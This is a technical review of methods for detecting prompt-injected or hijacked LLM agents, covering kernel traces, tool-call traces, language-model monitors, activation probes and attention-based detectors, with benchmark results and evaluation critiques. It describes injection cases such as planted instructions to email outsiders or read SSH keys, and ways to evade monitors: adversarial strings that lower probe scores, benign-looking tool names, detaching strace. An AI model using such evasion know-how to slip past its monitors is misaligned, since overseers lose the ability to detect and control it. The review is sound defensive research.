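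Qwen3-80B's near-perfect score should be interpreted with some caution. The 208 normal sessions came from only seven kinds of task, including arithmetic and a code review, and the detectors were tested on the same 208 in all five families. A detector could do well by recognising those few tasks. Averages also hide large differences between attacks. Llama separated every command injection from normal work but scored only 0.605 on credential theft, the attack many operators would worry about most.

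### False alarms at usable thresholds

AUROC is the study's main measure, but the appendices also give false-positive rates for the ACE sessions with MCP servers. This group contains 731 attacks and 1,140 sessions scored as normal.

| Detector | Attacks caught at default threshold | False-positive rate | Attacks caught with at most 1% false positives | Attacks caught with at most 5% false positives |
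|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, both kinds of evidence | 92.2% | 3.8% | 86.2% | 93.6% |
| TabPFN, both kinds of evidence | 91.7% | 4.0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, kernel evidence | 98.1% | 2.6% | 82.2% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, both kinds of evidence | 73.2% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 15.9% | 16.3% | – | – |

The three trained detectors could be useful at these rates, although XGBoost's strictest setting would produce about ten false alarms for each attack caught if one session in 1,000 were hijacked. Qwen3-80B's AUROC is misleading because the model gave many sessions the same few confidence scores, so any threshold that kept false positives below 5% also missed nearly all the attacks.

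Cisco's scanner checks the list of tools for suspicious phrases before the agent starts. It flagged attacks and normal sessions at about the same rate. Of the 82 malicious changes to MCP servers, 52 altered the server's behaviour without changing its tool list, so no scanner of that list could detect them. The other 30 often reworded a familiar trick.

These rates probably overstate how well the trained detectors work, because the detectors were trained on the same types of attack. The researchers also set the 1% and 5% thresholds on the same sessions they used to measure the results. They don't report false-positive rates for the trained detectors on unfamiliar attacks. Some of the false positives may be useful alerts, since the "normal" group includes sessions with a poisoned package that the agent never used.

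### Limits of the experiment

All the detectors score a session after it ends. By then an attacker may already have the credentials, so the results apply to investigation and clean-up rather than prevention. A session also ends when its container shuts down, so its trace would miss the harm from a scheduled task that runs later. *AgentLoupe* (2026), a paper on tracing agents from the kernel, describes a malicious hourly job of this kind.

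The attacks were staged, and the main agent was always the same. It refused to carry out three of the 17 threat models, so those contributed no successful attacks. Connections to fake addresses succeeded on the decoy network but would have failed on the real internet, which affects the network features. The tool list was saved only once, so it would not show changes a server made to its tools partway through a session.

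The recording method assumes that `strace` keeps working, but `strace` ran inside the same container as the agent, where a hijacked agent could try to detach it. The log would include such an attempt, but none of the 57 kernel features uses that type of system call. The method also requires a separate container for each session. King and colleagues leave three common arrangements for future work: agents that run directly on a shared machine, agents that were already running when monitoring began, and agents inside desktop applications or code editors.

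They also report no tests of attacks designed to evade these detectors. An attacker who knew the features could try to keep every count and ratio close to normal, for instance by stealing one small file and adding harmless reads to hide the extra activity.

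## Detectors that score records of tool calls

The detectors King and colleagues tested did worse with application evidence than with kernel evidence, but an operator whose agent uses tools on other companies' servers may have little other evidence. The usual application record is a trace, which lists a session's tool calls in order, with their arguments and often the tools' replies. To get a baseline, some trace detectors learn rules from normal sessions or track where each argument came from, while others use a neural network trained on labelled attacks or have a language model compare each action with the user's request.

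### Rules learned from past sessions

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls and the conditions under which the agent makes them. The paper's main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, and then calls one tool for each relevant department. The agent may send a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress to orthopaedics first or psychiatry first, so a detector that stored whole sequences would need an example of each order.

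TraceAegis avoids this by sorting the tools into levels. The keyword lookup is on the first level, the analysis is on the second, and the departments share the third because normal traces contain them in different orders. The detector then splits the patient's trace into two short units, keywords-analysis-orthopaedics and keywords-analysis-psychiatry. A language model summarises the arguments from units of the same form into a rule. If knee pain and arm pain both led to orthopaedics in normal sessions, the rule lists both as reasons to go there.

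The detector checks each new trace in two steps. It first flags any unit whose order it has never seen. If it has seen the order before, it checks the conditions and raises an alarm if, for example, foot pain leads to the ear, nose and throat clinic.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that files purchase requests. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, it reached an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of attacks caught, of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. The same model without the learned rules scored 0.850 and 0.842. Removing the levels reduced the clinic score the most, to 0.756, while removing the conditions reduced it to 0.908.

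Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, which works through five fixed stages. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences that the company's testers created. In one sequence, a planted file made the agent write its report before running the code it was meant to check. Liu and colleagues report no false-alarm count for this test.

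All three agents follow a set workflow, which suits a method that treats an unfamiliar order of steps as a violation. The method looks for any anomaly, not only hijacks. For example, the researchers count a faulty tool that maps a cough to psychiatry as an anomaly, even with no attacker involved.

### Where each argument came from

The order of tool calls is little help in detecting an attack that makes the agent send an ordinary payment to the wrong account. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks the source of each argument. An account number might come from the user's request, a trusted source such as her contacts, or an untrusted one such as an incoming email. The agent must name each argument's source and state whether it copied, derived or generated the value.

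Agent-Sentry checks each action before it runs. An XGBoost classifier estimates the probability of an attack from 17 features of the call sequence and the argument sources. Agent-Sentry allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher. For probabilities in between, an allowlist passes the action if its recipients, account numbers and similar values appeared in earlier normal sessions and come from trusted sources in the current one. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request. Another version uses hand-designed rules in place of XGBoost.

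An example from Agent-Sentry shows why the source of an address matters. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to email a colleague named Lily. In another, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but a planted instruction tells the agent to email Lily. A plain list of approved addresses has to allow both emails or block both. In the second case, Agent-Sentry finds that Lily's address came from an untrusted source and passes the action to the language model, which blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

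The paper's abstract states that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of normal sessions. These figures come from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which agents do tasks in simulated accounts while attackers plant instructions in the data. However, the researchers fitted the rules and the allowlist to the same traces they used for testing. The results on the same tasks were lower when they kept the two apart:

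| Data used to fit the detector | Version | Normal sessions allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test traces themselves | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Mainly other traces from the two benchmarks | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Mainly other traces from the two benchmarks | XGBoost | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| A larger set of generated tasks for the same agents | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| A larger set of generated tasks for the same agents | XGBoost | 64.4% | 90.9% |

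Agent-Sentry did much better when the researchers also tested it on the generated tasks. The XGBoost version, fitted and tested on different traces, then allowed 96.4% of normal sessions and blocked 96.8% of attacks. Sequeira and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how the benchmarks phrase their requests. A typical request tells the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so even the legitimate account number comes from an untrusted file. In most of the generated tasks, the user supplies at least one such value directly. XGBoost also did worse on the two benchmarks because they provided only 126 normal traces.

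A more basic weakness is that the source labels come from the language model the attacker is trying to hijack. Agent-Sentry checks some labels against the text, for example by looking for a value that supposedly came from the user in an email the agent read. Sequeira and colleagues say these checks reduce the dependence on the model but don't remove it. They also expect Agent-Sentry to miss some attacks whose content looks ordinary, such as a convincing fake invoice that contains the attacker's account number.

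### A neural network trained on labelled steps

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a network on examples of hijacked sessions from their own benchmark, AgentDrift. The benchmark contains 12,536 synthetic sessions, written by the language model Llama 3.3 70B, for email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical agents. An attack succeeds in 5,536 sessions, and the agent resists one in another 1,500. Of the rest, 4,000 are ordinary sessions and 1,500 are "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks, such as one in which the agent handles a genuine security warning.

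DriftNet turns each step into text that includes the tool's name, the arguments and the reply. An existing language model converts this text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Four more numbers describe the addresses in the arguments, including whether any is not among the user's known contacts. A small network takes the whole sequence as input, classifies the session, and labels each step as benign, the entry point of an attack, hijacked, or a resisted attack.

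In one session, a banking agent looks up the fees for a loan. The tool's reply includes an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside "security audit" address. The lookup itself is harmless, so the four address features are all zero. In the next step, the agent adds the outside address as a beneficiary, and three of the four features change. Because the network reads both steps together, it can connect the action to the reply that prompted it.

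On 1,722 test sessions whose tasks were not in the training data, DriftNet caught 763 of the 775 successful attacks and flagged 14 of the other 947 sessions, for an F1 score of 0.983. It flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks. It identified the exact entry point in 98.7% of the attacked sessions, which would help an operator decide which source to distrust and which actions to undo. But Pinjari and Saint-Germain warn that AgentDrift has regularities a detector can exploit. Looking up which fictional user and company a session involves is enough to classify 86% of sessions correctly.

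### A language model that compares actions with the request

AlignmentCheck uses the user's request as its baseline, so it needs no record of past sessions. It is part of *LlamaFirewall* (2025), an open-source set of agent safeguards that Meta uses in production. For each action, a language model is given the request and the agent's actions so far, and is prompted to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. AlignmentCheck flags the session if the model judges that any action does.

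Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a version of the monitor that receives the tools' names and arguments but not their replies. Leaving out the replies keeps most planted text away from the monitor, although the agent may copy some of it into an argument. But when a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the monitor can't check the account number against the file.

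### When few sessions are hijacked

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of trace detectors, including those of all four systems above. In test sets with both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied the share of anomalies, and only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

The researchers then ran their own tests on AgentDrift and AgentDojo. They built several simple detectors and reimplemented DriftNet's design because its code wasn't public. They also ran AlignmentCheck's released prompt on two language models, neither of which was Meta's default, without LlamaFirewall's separate filter for planted instructions. Their results therefore apply to those detectors and that prompt, not to the original TraceAegis, Agent-Sentry or DriftNet.

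To estimate how a detector would perform when attacks are rare, they used Axelsson's formula for precision, which combines the attack rate, the share of attacks caught (the true-positive rate) and the false-positive rate. One of their detectors was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Its features were the number of calls to each tool and ten measures of behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of the replies. On AgentDrift its AUROC was 0.879. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77.1% of those in the test data and flagged 19.2% of the other sessions. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, its precision is

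(0.02 × 0.771) / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.0154 / 0.2036 ≈ 0.076.

In 1,000 sessions, the detector would catch about 15 of the 20 hijacks and raise 188 false alarms, or roughly 12 for each hijack caught. For half the alarms to be real, it would have to catch the same number of hijacks with a false-positive rate of about 1.6%.

The next table shows the same calculation for the other detectors. We calculated the precision figures for TraceAegis, Agent-Sentry and DriftNet from their published results, assuming that performance stays the same when attacks become rare.

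| Detector and test data | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | 96.3% | 3.3% | 0.37 |
| Agent-Sentry with XGBoost, generated tasks | 96.8% | 3.6% | 0.35 |
| Agent-Sentry with rules, separate traces from the two benchmarks | 93.2% | 12.9% | 0.13 |
| DriftNet, AgentDrift | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression in the retest, AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
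| Sequence network in the retest, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.24 |

At this rate, most of DriftNet's alerts would be real if the operator's sessions resemble those in AgentDrift. A false positive also does more harm in Agent-Sentry than in the other detectors, because Agent-Sentry blocks the action and interrupts the user's work.

Precision depends on how common attacks are and on what the normal sessions are like. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of AgentDrift's ordinary sessions but 38.7% of its hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the normal sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all of them were hard negatives. The figure of 0.076 reflects a test set in which 27% of the normal sessions were hard negatives. That share might be larger for an agent that handles a company's security mail and is probably smaller for one that books meeting rooms.

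### Tools the detector has never seen

Agents gain new tools whenever someone installs a package or connects a service. To measure how this affects detection, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the test data and left the sessions otherwise unchanged. They calculated the share of tool calls that the detector could match to tools in its training data.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
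|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The sequence network reads the tool names in order along with the behaviour measures. It was best at ranking sessions when all the tools were known and worst when none were. The performance of the detector that ignored tool names didn't change. The order of the detectors changed when about half the calls went to known tools. When 48% did, the logistic regression with tool counts scored 0.825, no better than the one without them.

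The cause was inputs that never occurred in training. The logistic regression's score is a sum:

score = contribution of the tool counts + contribution of the behaviour measures + constant.

If every tool is new, all the tool counts are zero, which was not true of any training session. The first term is then the same for every session, so only the behaviour measures affect the ranking. In tests that withheld all the tools of one kind of agent, the detector ranked sessions worse than the behaviour-only version because it had learned the weights of the behaviour measures in combination with the tool counts. The fixed first term also multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven, which explains the many false alarms.

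The sequence network replaces any unfamiliar tool name with an "unknown tool" placeholder. This placeholder never appeared in the training data, so the network had not learned how to handle it and tended to treat it as a sign of attack. In the experiment by King and colleagues, the unfamiliar zero count of `/tmp` paths caused similar errors in TabPFN.

Dropout partly solves the problem of unknown tools. During training, the researchers replaced each tool name with the placeholder 20% of the time, so the network had to learn what the placeholder meant and how to use the other evidence when a tool was unknown. With dropout, the network's AUROC was 0.943 when all tools were known and 0.794 when none were, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. For the logistic regression, the researchers added a second copy of the training data with all the tool counts blanked out. When all the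 tools were new, the retrained model ranked sessions almost exactly as the behaviour-only version did.

Dropout doesn't solve the problem of where to set the threshold. Suppose normal sessions score around 3, attacks score around 8, and the threshold is 5. If a new type of work adds 4 points to every score, attacks still rank above normal sessions, but nearly every session raises an alarm.

The reimplementation of DriftNet had a similar problem, even though it had no untrained inputs. It represents each tool by the meaning of its name, so it can place a new tool near similar ones. When the researchers trained it on four kinds of agent and tested it on the fifth, its AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6% for medical agents, 4.9% for coding agents and 10.6% for web agents. For banking and email agents, the threshold instead made the detector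 miss attacks, and it caught only 34.5% and 62.0% of them.

Results from Abbasi and colleagues suggest that operators need at least some labelled sessions of their own to set a threshold. The team used 200 unlabelled sessions from each new kind of agent to reset the threshold so that it produced the usual number of alerts. The logistic regression still flagged 22 to 31% of harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, the sequence network caught only 12 to 27% of the attacks.

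AgentDrift probably exaggerates the problem of unfamiliar tools, because its five kinds of agent share no tools. When the researchers ran a similar test on AgentDojo, the logistic regression with tool counts did not consistently perform worse than the one without them.

### Recognising the task instead of the attack

The way researchers split the data can also make a detector appear better than it is. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured this effect on RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks, 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and the test data. Because different tasks use different tools, a detector can learn which tools go with which label for each task and score well without learning anything general about attacks.

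| Evidence | AUROC, random split | AUROC, different tasks in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, a code derived from the arguments, length of reply | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Embeddings of the arguments and replies | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Abbasi and colleagues found that separating the tasks barely changed the score on AgentDrift. A logistic regression on tool counts alone scored 0.777 on the ordinary split and 0.788 on unfamiliar tasks. Each kind of agent in AgentDrift has the same set of tools for all its tasks, so the tools don't reveal which task it is doing. A split by task therefore removes this shortcut in some datasets but can't show how a detector will handle new tools.

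The score of 0.891 may still be too high. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight. Zavrak acknowledges that the embeddings may have partly captured that model's writing style.

### From one benchmark to another

A company that adopts a published detector will use it on agents, tools and attacks that all differ from those in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues approximated this by training detectors on AgentDrift and testing them on AgentDojo. Their AgentDojo data were recordings of five language models doing the benchmark's tasks, with 2,294 successful attacks and 392 normal sessions. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift. For comparison, they trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on other tasks from that benchmark.

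| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Reimplementation of DriftNet | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo. At its original threshold, the logistic regression with tool counts flagged 22.5% of the attacks and 22.4% of the normal sessions. The last column shows that most of these methods could learn to detect AgentDojo's attacks from suitable examples. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks, their definition of a successful attack and how their sessions were produced, so the experiment can't show which difference contributed most to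 the detectors' failure.

### What the content detectors had learned

The most revealing result comes from the word-frequency detector, which gives a weight to each word or pair of words in the trace. It scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and raised no false alarms in the test, so a detector can get a near-perfect score there without representing what the agent was trying to do.

The word with the strongest weight towards "normal" was "2026". It appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions and 85% of resisted attacks, but in only 5% of successful attacks and in none of the hard negatives. The model that wrote the sessions used a different template for each category, and only some templates included the year. When the researchers removed all the digits, the score barely changed, because many other words also revealed the template.

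On AgentDojo, the same method had mostly learned to recognise the attack text. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of successful attacks, in 94.7% of unsuccessful ones and in no normal session. A rule that looks for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. The rule detects that somebody planted an instruction, but not whether the agent followed it, and it would miss an attacker who used different words. More generally, a detector is fragile if it relies on something the attacker controls, such as the wording or length of planted text.

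These shortcuts explain how a detector can be almost perfect on each benchmark but useless when transferred to the other. The reimplementation of DriftNet scored 0.998 on AgentDrift and 0.481 when transferred. The shortcuts also make DriftNet's published score hard to interpret, because Pinjari and Saint-Germain's original network reads the same kind of text from the same synthetic sessions and may have benefited from the templates too.

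### How the untrained monitor did

AlignmentCheck was the only detector in the retest that worked on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo it reached an AUROC of 0.930 with the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Anthropic's commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5. It had no training data, so it could not learn a dataset's quirks, but Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined the prompt for that benchmark.

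Its alerts were less useful than these scores suggest. The table shows the results of following AlignmentCheck's own rule, which flags a session if the model flags any action in it.

| Language model | Benchmark | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
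| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

On AgentDojo, an operator using Llama would get about nine false alarms for each real one. Claude reduced this to about two, which an analyst could probably manage, but that estimate is based on only about 15 flagged sessions out of 392, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude's precision runs from 0.203 to 0.591. On AgentDrift, Claude with the same prompt raised more false alarms than Llama, which may have had an advantage because a model of the same family wrote the sessions. A better language model therefore doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms, and operators have to measure the rate on their own agents.

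AlignmentCheck also raised fewer false alarms on attacks that failed. It flagged 6.3% of AgentDojo's unsuccessful attacks when run with Claude and 21.2% with Llama, compared with 30.8% for the word-frequency detector trained on AgentDojo. This makes sense because AlignmentCheck checks what the agent did, and an agent that ignores a planted instruction does nothing unusual.

The monitor still depends on tool names. Hiding them lowered Llama's AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765. Whoever writes a third-party tool package chooses its tool names, so an attacker could give a harmful tool a harmless name.

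The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry's language model as the only defence on their generated tasks. With a tuned prompt, it allowed 98.0% of normal sessions and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With a plain prompt, the same model allowed 82.0% and blocked 75.5%. Running the model on every action added about 2.4 seconds to an average session, but the delay was less than a tenth of a second when the classifier and allowlist decided most cases first.

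## Signals from inside the model

An operator who runs the language model can also look for signs of a hijack in its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes input. Programmers don't assign meanings to activations as they do to the variables in an ordinary program such as `sendmail`, so researchers have to learn from examples which patterns occur when the input contains a planted instruction. They usually use a linear probe, which is a logistic regression or similar classifier that takes the activations as its features.

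In a stage called prefill, a model processes its entire input before it produces the first word of a reply. A probe that reads activations at this stage can raise an alarm before the agent requests a tool call.

### Comparing the model before and after it reads

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, look for a change in the task the model is about to perform. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to write some code instead. Their method has four steps:

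1. Give the model only the user's request, in a template that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out. Record the activations at the last token of the input, before the model writes anything.
2. Give it the request and the web page together in the same template, and record the activations at the last token again.
3. Subtract the first set of activations from the second.
4. Feed the difference to a logistic regression trained on clean and poisoned examples.

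If *h* stands for the activations of one layer, the calculation is

Δ = *h*(request + page) − *h*(request)

probability of an injection = σ(*w* · Δ + *b*),

where *w* and *b* are learned and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The subtraction gives the probe a starting point for comparison, which it needs because users can ask for anything.

The researchers built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples, mostly by pairing questions with Wikipedia paragraphs and inserting an extra task into some of them. The inserted tasks were harmless in the training data, such as trivia questions, but the test data included malicious requests, coding tasks and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). On six open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, probes on the best layers reached an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher, compared with 0.62 to 0.83 for probes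 on the first layer.

In a smaller but more informative experiment, the poisoned paragraphs contained an instruction to answer a question about the text, while the clean ones contained similar questions worded as ordinary prose, with phrases like "you may be wondering". On a small Phi-3 model, probes on the middle and late layers still scored 0.989 to 0.997, while probes on two earlier layers scored 0.618 and 0.577. The middle and late layers therefore reflected more than a change of topic or the presence of a question.

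The probe's AUROC fell to 0.934 on about 13,000 private examples that included long documents, several languages, code and subtly worded injections. A commercial text classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959. After retraining on the same data, the probe scored 0.989. Like the detectors that read tool calls, it needs training examples that resemble the operator's own traffic. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites an experiment by Fomin in which activation probes had partly learned to recognise which dataset an example came from, and did much worse on datasets missing from their training.

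### An attacker who targets the probe

Abdelnabi and colleagues tried two attacks on their own detector. One described the planted instruction as a step in the user's task, and the other told the model to lie about it. Neither escaped detection, but both were written by hand.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tests a stronger attacker, who has the model's weights. An automatic search finds a string of characters that lowers the score of a single-layer probe while the model still follows the injection. At a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate, the probe's detection rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 100% to 47.5%. Without the added string, the same kind of probe separated attacks from harmless lookalikes with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a text classifier.

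The string barely affected the text classifier, which caught 62.5% of attacks without it and 60.0% with it. Using both detectors would therefore make evasion harder, although an attacker could presumably search for a string that fools both. Subtracting activations may also help, because the string would have to work for user requests the attacker can't see. Abdelnabi and colleagues make that argument, but their two handwritten attacks don't test it.

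### What a near-perfect score can hide

A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to an attack. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied this problem in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, using agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes both images and text, and inserted one attack into each task. The attack was a visible banner on the screenshot, text in the page's accessibility data (the description that screen readers use), or text in a tool's reply. The probe read 107,520 numbers at each step, and the researchers set aside 20 of the tasks for testing.

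The probe detected the banners with an AUROC of 0.998. To find out what it was responding to, the researchers replaced the malicious text with other content, kept the banner's position, font and colour the same, and scored the results with the same probe.

| Content of the banner | AUROC against steps without a banner | AUROC of malicious banners against this one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
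| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.327–0.647) |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.585–0.867) |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.970–1.000) |

The probe flagged gibberish as readily as an attack, so the score of 0.998 is mostly evidence that it could detect a banner containing text. It ranked malicious instructions above harmless ones more often than not, so it may have been somewhat sensitive to meaning. The gibberish also kept the attack text's punctuation and capitalization, so the probe may have responded to that style.

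For attacks in text, the probe scored only 0.705 and 0.771. A logistic regression scored 1.000 on both using four numbers: the step's position, the task's length, the prompt's length, and the difference in length from the clean version of the same step. Inserting text always makes the prompt longer, so the last number identifies the attacks. A deployed monitor wouldn't have the clean version, so the regression isn't a usable detector, but its score shows that the test was too easy to measure whether a probe recognizes attacks. When the researchers compared the attacks with harmless text of roughly equal length, the probe tended to score the harmless text higher, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362.

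Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a probe's score should also report:

- the score of a simple baseline that uses only facts such as length, on the same split of the data;
- the AUROC of attacks against harmless content that looks the same, as well as against clean inputs;
- confidence intervals that treat a whole task as one observation, because its steps are not independent.

Their evidence comes from one model, one benchmark and only five harmless instructions, and they added these checks after seeing the high score. The recommendations are still sensible because the checks take little effort. Abdelnabi and colleagues had already run a comparable check using naturally worded questions, so their result is harder to dismiss as an effect of inserted text.

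### Tracing a tool call through attention

Another group of detectors uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. For each new token, many components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, and each head's weights add up to 1. These weights roughly indicate which parts of the input influenced the output.

*MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses signals from inside the model to detect poisoned tool descriptions. In one example, a user asks an agent to create a directory, but the description of an unrelated tool includes an instruction to read an SSH key file first. The model then calls a legitimate file-reading tool. The poisoned tool never runs, so the record of executed calls contains nothing from the attacker's server.

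After the model writes a tool call, MindGuard measures how strongly the call depends on the user's request, each tool description and earlier results. It examines the choice of tool separately from the arguments, because an attacker may leave the choice of tool unchanged and alter only an argument, such as the recipient of an email.

The raw weights are noisy. Some tokens with little relevant meaning attract a lot of attention regardless of the task, so MindGuard filters them out. It then squares the remaining weights before adding them up, which prevents many tiny values from looking like a strong influence. A hundred weights of 0.001 add up to 0.1, the same as one weight of 0.1, but after squaring, their total is 100 times smaller than the square of the single weight.

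For every tool that the model did not call, MindGuard calculates

α = influence of that tool's description / (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool's description).

Suppose the influences are 0.5 for an uncalled tool, 0.2 for the request and 0.1 for the called tool. Then α is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 1.7. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would flag the call and identify the uncalled tool as the source.

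Wang and colleagues tested seven model configurations and report average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. It was 94% to 99% when the normal calls came from sessions with no poisoned tool, and 82% to 98% when they came from sessions where a poisoned description was present but had no effect. The figures also depend on how common attacks were in each test. On Phi-4, 676 of the 880 calls in the second comparison were attacks, so flagging calls at random would have given an average precision of about 77%.

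On Qwen3-8B, a fixed threshold of 0.9 caught 91.2% of the poisoned calls. It flagged 0.9% of normal calls in poisoned sessions and none of the 479 calls in clean sessions. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate in clean sessions could still be about 0.6%. If one call in 1,000 were poisoned, that rate would produce around seven false alarms for each poisoned call caught.

The ratio tests only tool descriptions, so it doesn't cover instructions planted in a document or web page. It also assumes that one tool's description should never influence a call to another. Honest descriptions sometimes say which tool to use first, which might cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention doesn't prove causation. They argue that an attacker would struggle to steer the model without drawing the model's attention, but they haven't tested an attack designed to do so.

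### Presence, compliance and harm

A planted instruction may be present without the model following it, and the model may follow it without causing harm. Most probes learn from labels that record only whether the instruction is present.

The probe in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reads a single layer just before the model begins its reply and is trained to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. Gupta and Tembey report that probes of this kind scored 0.959 to 0.976 on Qwen3-8B, while probes trained to predict whether the attack would succeed scored 0.825 to 0.891. They also report that in 47.0% of 634 turns where the probe correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly identified the risk in its output but took no defensive action.

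Gupta and Tembey then tested five methods on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, using 2,000 attacks for each model. They counted an attack as successful if the model's response materially followed the planted instruction. The table gives the AUROC for successful and unsuccessful attacks, each compared with the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

| Method | What it measures | Qwen: successful / unsuccessful | Gemma: successful / unsuccessful |
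|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Patterns at the last input token | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |
| J-lens | Concepts the model might put into words | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | Outside text that resembles a trusted instruction | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | Patterns that follow an injected tool result | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |

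PIShield was better at detecting attacks that failed than attacks that worked, and on Qwen it missed many that worked. Attention Tracker was better at detecting attacks that worked, on both models. Both results are plausible, because a model has to use the planted text to follow it, while an obvious attack may be easy both to recognise and to resist.

In this comparison, however, the successful and unsuccessful attacks were different texts, and the researchers had rewritten some of the successful ones to make them work. Attention Tracker may therefore respond partly to the wording of effective attacks. The researchers also adapted the methods to a common prompt format, so the scores don't show which original design is best.

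Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, train separate probes for presence and compliance. Both use the share of attention that each head gives to the developer's instructions rather than to outside data:

ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data).

BASIS refuses an input only if one probe predicts that it contains an injection and the other predicts that the model will follow that injection. Qin and colleagues measure unnecessary refusals as the share of injections the model would resist that a defence blocks. If the model would resist 90 out of 100 injections, a perfect presence detector that blocks all 100 scores 100% on this measure, even though it has no false positives in the usual sense.

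Whether a detector should look for the presence of an injection or predict the model's compliance with it depends on what the operator does with an alert. If a customer-service agent blocks every document that contains an injection, an attacker can disable it with injections the model would have ignored, so predicting compliance is more useful there. Presence matters more for an investigation, because a poisoned page that one model resists may succeed against another. Abdelnabi and colleagues chose to detect presence, and found that their distance measure was similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task.

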